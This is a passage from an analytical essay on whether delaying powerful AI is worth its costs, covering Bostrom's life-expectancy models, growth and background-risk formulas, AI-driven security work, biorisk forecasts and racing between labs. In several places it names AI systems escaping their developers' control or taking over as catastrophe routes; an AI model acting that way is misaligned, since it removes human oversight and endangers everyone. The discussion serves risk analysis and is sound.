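Häggström also says that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly objected on LessWrong that in the surgery comparison a planner decides when to operate without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the risks and benefits first. That seems a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that a developer cannot use the calculation to decide whether she is entitled to launch, because everyone else is in the patient's position.

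Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued against the person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of existing people. He thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, yet the view implies that nothing bad would have happened. He also argued that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have gambled humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality. Another commenter doubted that people care that much about posterity, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

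Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth analysing separately. He also said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. But Habryka's example needs only a modest concern for the future, and even that changes the results a lot. One commenter reran the simple model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. At 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

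The same commenter objected to the 97% figure and imagined someone who could give 3% of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97%. The expected number of years per person is the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer this plan to the launch, since the survivors could rebuild, yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, a distinction that also affects who should bear the burden of proof.

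His reply leaves a much narrower claim, that life expectancy is one reason among several, and the commenter's example suggests that other reasons can easily outweigh it. The objection is weaker when the risk is modest. Many people would accept a treatment with a 2% chance of killing them if it offered centuries of healthy life, and it is much less obvious that a whole population would be wrong to do so.

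Other readers disputed the list of outcomes. One pointed out that an AI loyal to a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. L would then be more than the 40 years people have left, and the bar for building would rise. Another complained that Bostrom had not estimated how likely medicine is to extend lives substantially without powerful AI. Bostrom had modelled the effect of such a breakthrough but gave no probability for it. In his scenario where powerful AI is already available, with a 50% initial risk and a low discount rate of 1.5%, a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year would make a pause of about 15 years worthwhile. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow.

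### Counting everyone who might live later

Bostrom came to a nearly opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which takes an impersonal view. If people could eventually settle our galaxy and its neighbours, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his lower estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

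At 20% risk, a one-year delay must reduce the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile on one paper's person-affecting model, but by only about one billionth on the other's impersonal calculation. Any serious safety work would meet the second requirement, provided the delay did not add dangers of its own. On the impersonal view, only never building powerful AI would be a disaster, because that could lose nearly the whole future.

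In 2003, Bostrom had already noted that someone who counts only existing people should care about speed as well as safety, since those people have to survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper develops that point in detail. He had also planned to include an impersonal analysis, but left it for future work that he says "might never get done".

A person who is unsure which view is right can give both some weight instead of choosing between 8 months and 10 million years. The commenter's 10% sacrifice is one way to do this, and it leads to a delay of around a decade. Adding up the lives on both views would make the answer depend entirely on the trillions of possible people, which many would find as hard to accept as ignoring them.

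In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) questions whether reaching the future sooner is good, even for someone who counts all future people. Suppose that everything humanity would have achieved happens one year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as that of an astronomical event, people get one more year at the most advanced stage, which could be extremely valuable. But if progress also brings the end forward by a year, perhaps because a new technology causes it, humanity's history is the same but one year shorter. Ord concludes that speeding up progress could be good or bad, and that we know too little about how humanity will end to say which. He suggests paying more attention to which technologies come first.

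If powerful AI causes extinction, having it a year earlier brings extinction forward by a year. If it is safe and would protect people from every other threat, having it earlier may postpone extinction. Whether faster progress is a benefit therefore depends partly on the risk from AI, so an objector cannot assume the benefit and then weigh it against that risk.

### What extra wealth is worth

The gain in Bostrom's models comes from longer and better lives. Jones (2024), an economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk people should accept for economic growth. In his main example, using AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. People can stop using it at any time, which ends the risk, and they keep the income they have gained. Jones also assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's income, based on how much people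 pay to avoid small risks of death.

A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing about 6% of a year's income for each year of life at stake. The growth is worth 10%, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, another 10% matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, because the risk then cancels out the benefit of the growth.

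How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's income does the same amount of good however rich the person is. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling does much less good than the last.

| γ | Years of using AI | Income multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
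| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With the same AI and the same growth, one group of people should accept a one in three chance of extinction, while another should accept only a one in fifty chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, neither group should use AI at all, because the 10% gain from growth would be smaller than the 12% loss from the risk.

Even unlimited wealth might not justify much risk of extinction. When γ is 2, the value of income has a ceiling, so by the same arithmetic, infinite income would justify at most a 14% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the limit is about 8%.

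Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer. Additional years of life don't lose their value the way additional income does, and they are also what extinction takes away. If all years counted equally, someone who would live twice as long after a successful launch could accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that reason alone. An objector who wants to justify a large risk therefore needs to argue that powerful AI would extend lives, preferably soon, because even enormous wealth would justify much less risk.

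### How quickly the benefits would arrive

In Bostrom's models, death rates can fall as soon as powerful AI launches successfully, but medical advances have always taken time to reach patients. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and went from a biological target to a candidate drug in only about 18 months. It first tested the drug in people in late 2021 and did not publish the results of a mid-stage trial until 2025. A drug normally must then pass a larger trial before regulators approve it.

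Delaying powerful AI by even a year or two would lose lives if the trials simply come afterwards. Suppose treatments always arrive ten years after powerful AI does. Delaying the AI by a year then delays the treatments by a year, and another year's worth of people die without them. In Bostrom's simple model, a ten-year lag lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97.1% to 96.4%, and lengthens the best delay at 20% risk and 10% yearly progress only from 8 months to 9.

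Delaying powerful AI does less harm if something other than AI is limiting medical progress. If laboratories and hospitals already have more promising ideas than they can test, they can keep testing them with existing AI during the delay. A one-year delay in powerful AI might then delay treatments by only three months, which would cause about a quarter as many deaths as delaying them by a full year.

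The history of drug research gives this idea some support. Between 1950 and 2010, chemists and biologists became far faster at making and screening possible drugs. Yet the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs probably explain part of the decline, but the decline still suggests that finding candidates faster is not enough to produce cures faster.

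Powerful AI could also help with testing. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so an AI that could predict which ones would fail might save years of wasted testing. It could run laboratory experiments around the clock. The final trials of a treatment against ageing would be harder to speed up, because people would have to take the treatment for years before anyone could be sure it made them live longer.

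Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster medicine can move. Regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments paid companies to prepare for mass production before the trials had results, regulators reviewed data as it came in, and so many people were catching the virus that large trials produced answers within months. Better ideas from years of earlier research also helped, but much of the time saved came from money and changes in how institutions worked. People could make some of those changes for other diseases without powerful AI.

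Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a more general argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They therefore recommend reforming institutions. If they are right, delaying frontier AI would lose less than Bostrom's models imply, and institutional reform during the delay could save some of the lives that would otherwise be lost to it.

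An objector can reply that slow institutions would limit the damage from powerful AI as well as its benefits, so people should also be less afraid of it. That is plausible for harms that depend on businesses or governments adopting AI. It is less plausible for a system that escapes its developers' control, because it could cause harm without anyone's approval, while a cure would still need clinical trials.

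People would still have specialised medical AI during a delay, and supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence think it could provide much of the benefit by itself. A delay therefore loses only what powerful AI would have added to those tools in the meantime. That loss is still enormous if powerful AI would cure ageing within a few years, since each year of waiting could deprive more than 60 million people of much longer lives. If powerful AI would instead add to a queue of drugs waiting for trials, far fewer people would die because of a few years' delay, and a fairly small reduction in the transition risk would be enough to justify the delay.

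## Does delay leave people exposed to dangers that AI could prevent?

Disease and ageing kill people one at a time, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill most of humanity at once. Powerful AI might help people prevent or survive such a disaster, so each year of delay is another year without that protection. This matters even on the impersonal view, because Bostrom's case for accepting delays of millions of years left out the chance that humanity would not last that long. If the background risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the first thousand years.

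### When to stop waiting

People face the background risk every year until powerful AI is launched, and the transition risk once, at launch. Waiting adds to the background risk but gives safety researchers time to reduce the transition risk. Binder published a model of this trade-off in 2021, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits Binder and Bostrom with the condition under which further waiting is worthwhile.

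In Binder's model, a catastrophe of either kind ends humanity, and a successful launch ends all further danger. Let h be the background risk per year, r the transition risk of launching today, and k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces r. If people wait t years and then launch, humanity survives with probability

e^(−ht) × (1 − re^(−kt))

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer reduces the transition risk at a rate of kr a year. It also exposes people to the background risk h, which makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well, and that has a probability of 1 − r. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as kr is greater than h(1 − r), which is the same as

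r > h / (h + k)

People should launch once r has fallen to h / (h + k).

Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and safety work reduces it at 5% a year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the transition risk falls to 0.001 / 0.051, or about 2%, which takes about 33 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%. The transition risk is already below that, so people should build now, and waiting 33 years would reduce the chance of survival from 90% to 71%. Building now becomes the better choice when the background risk exceeds about 0.56% a year.

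Here are the best waiting times for other rates of safety progress, again starting from a 10% transition risk:

| Background risk per year | k = 1% | k = 5% | k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 231 years | 78 years | 26 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 33 years | 15 years |
| 1% | Build now | Build now | 4 years |

Binder pointed out that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the launch is, because otherwise a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Binder also noted that a government worried about its own survival faces a higher background risk, h, than humanity does. A country can be destroyed in a war that most of the world survives, so its government may be willing to launch at a risk that is much too high for everyone else.

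The model favors the objection by assuming that powerful AI would remove the whole background risk. If AI would remove only part of it, only that part should count as h. If the background risk is 1% a year and AI would remove half of it, people should wait about two years instead of building now.

The rate of safety progress is even harder to estimate, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the transition risk. In Gan's main scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve that risk every 2.9 months. At that rate, a 10% transition risk would justify waiting about 14 months even if the background risk were 1% a year. If research instead reduced the transition risk by 5% a year, halving it would take 14 years. Someone who favours building now because of background risk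 therefore also has to argue that safety research is slow or that the transition risk is already small.

### Can faster progress make people safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend the argument from AI to technology in general. In their simplest model, the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the yearly danger at that level, the total danger over all of history is

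∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed through some range of levels halves the time spent there, and so halves the danger from that range. If technology eventually makes the world safe, getting there sooner reduces the total danger. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen at some point regardless of the speed. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because people then face the same danger every year for ever.

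Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly danger may therefore rise as technology advances and then fall as people spend more on protection. In one simulation, the danger is 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. An extra 1.1% risk from the transition would cancel this gain.

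They acknowledge that the result is much less clear for transition risk. If doubling the speed of development exactly doubles the yearly danger, the speed makes no difference to the total. If it more than doubles the danger, going slower is safer. The second seems likely for powerful AI, since hurrying leaves less time for safety work. If all the danger comes from developing new technology, the safest choice is to stop altogether.

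The result also assumes that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which a dangerous technology advances while separate safety measures improve on their own schedule. Without any speedup, the safety measures improve fast enough to give humanity a good chance of lasting indefinitely. Speeding up only the dangerous technology makes a catastrophe certain. Delaying AI does the reverse, slowing one technology while work on vaccines and disease detection can continue. The model is therefore a better argument against halting progress in general than against pausing frontier AI.

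In the later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the lowest-risk rate of technological growth is typically positive "and may easily be high". Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes the paper to show that pausing "merely increases exposure time". But Smith also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

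Carl Shulman raised a different problem in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft. Even rich countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear their competitors, so wealth alone may not make them careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

### How large is the background risk?

Natural causes contribute very little to the risk of human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of a natural extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Almost all the rest of the risk comes from human technology, especially nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

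*Differential technological development*, by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a simple comparison between the risk of extinction from AI and the risk from other causes. It uses estimates from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread over 85 years, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, each year of delay would reduce it by only 0.125 points, so on these figures getting AI sooner is slightly safer.

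More recent estimates often give a different answer. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarise a 2022 tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Their summary also lists figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts. The table applies Open Philanthropy's assumption about safety research to all these estimates. It calculates the risk from other causes by subtracting the AI figure from the total, which gives only a rough guide when the figures are medians.

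| Estimate | Kind of disaster | Risk from AI | Risk from other causes | Yearly fall in AI risk, in points | Yearly risk from other causes, in points | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 14% | 0.125 | 0.16 | Sooner |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.6% | 0.010 | 0.008 | Later, barely |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 0.05 | 0.09 | Sooner |
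| Ord, 2020 | Humanity's potential destroyed by 2120 | 10% | 6.7% | 0.25 | 0.07 | Later |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.07 | Later |

All of these estimates put the background risk far below 1% a year. Most are close to the 0.1% in the first worked case, and the superforecasters' figure for extinction is less than a tenth of that. The rows differ mainly in how dangerous people think AI is. In 2022 many superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon, or at all. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, which would make delay clearly safer in the second row too.

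All of these numbers have a weak basis. Open Philanthropy had "little confidence" in the conference's estimates and thought the participants were probably unusually worried. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the tournament rewarded people for correctly guessing what other participants would predict. The superforecasters' answers also don't fit together well. Their estimate of total extinction risk leaves about 0.6% for everything except AI, but their separate estimates for nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to only about 0.09%.

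Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' long-range views with their accuracy on the first 38 questions whose answers became known, and finds almost no correlation. On average, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

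The survey of AI experts also gives some reason to doubt that powerful AI would remove the background risk. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and thinks AI would account for roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk in that case. That implies a risk of about 5% from other causes, the same as in the scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The inference is rough, but these experts don't seem to expect much protection from more powerful AI.

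Nuclear war may be one reason. It accounts for 4 of the roughly 7 points the superforecasters assigned to non-AI catastrophes, and Open Philanthropy noted that people could still use nuclear weapons after advanced AI arrived. If powerful AI did nothing to prevent nuclear war, the yearly danger it could remove in the table's third row would fall from 0.09 points to about 0.04, and delay would become the safer choice there too.

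### Software security in 2026

Software security is the best example of AI working as a defence, because people have already tried it there on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports, the company did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a group of organisations, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software first. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had used it to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.

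Anthropic has kept a form of this arrangement. In November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it announced two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

These results partly support the objector. If Anthropic had never built the model, many of those flaws would probably still be there for someone else to find. But Anthropic described the project as an effort to secure software before people could use more capable AI to attack it. Much of the danger therefore came from the same technology as the defence, and if everyone had delayed AI, attackers would have got their tools later too.

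A flaw in a signature scheme called HAWK is better evidence for the objection. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist attacks by quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic reported in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. The weakness was in the scheme's mathematics and would have existed without AI, so a delay could have left people relying on a weaker scheme than they thought.

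But finding flaws makes no one safer until someone fixes them. Anthropic says that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. A more powerful model that only found more flaws would add to the backlog of unpatched ones. A model that could write and test reliable patches would help more, but organisations would still have to install the patches without breaking anything.

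Hurried patching has its own dangers. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. But organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage. An outage like that is worth accepting to avoid a serious attack, but it suggests that defenders can fall behind because they have limited staff and testing time, and finding flaws faster would not fix that.

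### Which defences need powerful AI?

Delaying powerful AI deprives people only of protection they could not get in other ways. Without a stronger model, people can patch the flaws that Mythos Preview has found, monitor wastewater for new diseases, and check orders for synthetic DNA so that companies don't sell someone the parts of a dangerous virus. But powerful AI might be necessary to design treatments very quickly against an unfamiliar pathogen, or to stop a dangerous AI that a rival developer had built.

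Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for choosing the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones instead of changing the speed of everything. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* recommends this strategy to reduce AI risk and other risks together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also think encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research.

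Under the waiting-time formula, people should build powerful AI now if the background risk is 1% a year, the transition risk is 10% and safety progress is 5% a year. If they used existing technology to remove three quarters of the background risk, they should wait about 15 years. Building defences now therefore weakens the case for hurrying to build powerful AI. The defences would also be useful if it arrived early anyway.

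The strategy is harder to apply within AI, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic dealt with this by controlling who could use Mythos Preview and when. Delaying public access gave defenders a head start, so this example supports delaying general release more clearly than it supports building faster.

### Dangers that grow with AI

AI can increase the background risk, for example in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. AI had already matched the virologists when the study came out, although most participants had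 not expected this until after 2030.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion about lone attackers. It estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps with planning attacks and enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make viruses as complex as influenza. Precautions could greatly reduce the risk. These percentages should not go into the waiting-time formula as h, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is terrible but very far from extinction.

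Experts expect something similar in cybercrime. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the losses Americans report to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasts include AI's help to defenders as well as attackers, so these experts expect faster progress to increase losses overall, at least for the next few years.

Whether such dangers count against delay depends on who is delaying. If only one company stops, the others keep improving the tools that attackers use, and people may well need that company's help. If every company stops, those tools stop improving too, and people don't face the extra danger that new models would have brought.

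However, Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which continues throughout the pause. Nobody can take back models that anyone can download. If today's AI already helps attackers more than defenders, a long pause could hold the world at a particularly dangerous level, much like the permanent halt in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The best reply for supporters of a pause is that people could use the time and existing AI to patch software and screen DNA orders.

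## Should a careful developer build first because others would be less careful?

A pause restrains only the developers who observe it, so a less careful developer may build instead. Even people who are otherwise very worried about AI find this third loss in the objection persuasive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen without him.

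Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, applies the argument to a single company. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

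Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument as it applies to a single country before attacking it. It has four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. This version is about who controls AI as well as whether AI is safe. An American official who accepts it would regard a perfectly safe system controlled by the Chinese government as a disaster.

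### A rival with twice the risk

Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful developer refrains, the rival is 90% likely to build its system, which leaves a risk of 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Building therefore seems safer than refraining.

But that comparison assumes the rival gives up. If the rival is still 90% likely to build, and the two risks are independent, people have to survive both systems. The risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.82, or about 26%, which is higher than the risk from refraining.

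In general, let a be the careful developer's risk and b the rival's. Let q be the chance that the rival builds if the careful developer refrains, and q′ the chance that it builds if she goes ahead. Building is safer when

a + (1 − a) × q′ × b < q × b

With the numbers above, q′ has to be below 44%. Building first must therefore cut the rival's chance of building by more than half.

| What the careful developer does | Chance that the rival builds | Risk of the rival's system | Total risk |
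|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Builds, and the rival gives up | 0% | – | 10% |
| Builds, and the rival is half as likely to build | 45% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Builds, and the rival copies her precautions | 90% | 10% | 18.1% |
| Builds, and nothing else changes | 90% | 20% | 26.2% |
| Builds, and the rival hurries to catch up | 100% | 30% | 37% |

The risks might not be independent, since both developers could use the same flawed methods. Suppose the rival's system would fail in every case where the careful developer's would, and in some others too. Building then leaves a risk of 19%, still slightly worse than refraining. A second dangerous system cannot make people safer unless it changes what the rival does or protects them from what the rival builds. Amodei hopes for that kind of protection, but in this example a safe system would have to prevent about half the catastrophes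 that the rival's would cause.

Hurrying also makes the careful developer less careful. If hurrying raised her risk from 10% to 15%, she would have to reduce the rival's chance of building below 18%. If it raised her risk to 18%, she would gain nothing even if the rival gave up.

Building first may not make a rival give up. A successful launch might take the rival's customers, but it might instead convince the rival's investors that powerful AI is possible and worth paying for. Applied to countries, the argument depends on the winner becoming strong enough to stop everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would happen. AI may improve in many small steps, in which case a country would have to be far ahead, not just first, to dominate. A rival could stay close by stealing the leader's model. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level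 scale, and only level five withstands the best-resourced states. A rival that thought it was losing could also sabotage data centres or even fire missiles at them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that these points are not conclusive, but an objector needs fairly strong evidence that they are wrong.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei's theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful even if they don't give up. It can do this by showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and good practices attract talented people. When recruits join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He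 says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

With a single rival, this influence has to be very strong for building to be the safer choice. If the rival remains 90% likely to build, its risk has to fall from 20% to just below 10%, which means it must become slightly safer than the company it is imitating. Influence matters more when there are several rivals. With three rivals like the one in the example, refraining leaves a 45% risk that at least one causes a catastrophe, and building is safer if it brings each rival's risk below about 17%. The Race to the Top is therefore more plausible in an industry with several leading companies than in a contest between two, because each rival has to improve much less.

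The evidence for Amodei's strategy is still thin. His story about recruits shows that companies notice what attracts staff, but a company can adopt a popular practice without becoming much less likely to cause a catastrophe. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Any estimate of the benefit of leading has to subtract the harm from that acceleration. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If so, it supports taking part responsibly more than it supports building first.

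Recent events suggest that rivals' behaviour isn't fixed. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). OpenAI reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to make time for safety and security work, and says that doing so harmed its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It is much harder to tell whether either company was following the other's example.

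### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' safety frameworks also take account of what their rivals do. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

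The current version, in force since July, has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as that takes, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
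- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation in the rival argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a weaker promise. Restraint also depends on strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A company unsure about its rivals therefore has no firm commitment to wait.

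These clauses could soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and does not think its newest released model has reached the threshold. It has since taken some steps alone, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read its first filing in October as saying that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the industry did.

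OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, has a looser clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it says, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reports that overall risk must not increase as a result. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way, but OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* classified a new model under it.

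The condition about overall risk makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan a biological attack, a second model with the same weakness may give attackers little extra help. The condition makes less sense for systems that might escape their developers' control, because each new system is another chance to lose control. In the example, matching the rival's carelessness would raise the total risk from 18% to about 34%, since the careful developer's own system would then have a 20% risk too. Companies may also treat each other's lapses as permission, so one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

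### Does racing make rivals race?

In the rival argument, the developer has no influence over what others will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that what others do depends partly on what the developer does. They describe the choice facing two countries with a payoff matrix, which they revise three times. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

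| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt. A country still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does better by holding back if its rival holds back, so two countries that trust each other have no reason to race.

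Several arguments support the first revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe: AI that takes over, people who misuse obedient AI, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AI, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI do what its developers intend would deal only with the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, and a race leaves too little time to develop them. Racing also hurts safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests that reveal danger are also of little use to a country that feels unable to stop.

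The third row supports their conclusion somewhat less than they suggest. They point out that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country gets 3 either way if its rival refrains. But racing is still never worse than refraining, and it is better if the rival races. A country that thought its rival's choice was independent of its own would have no reason to hold back until the last revision, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the assumption that cooperation can work.

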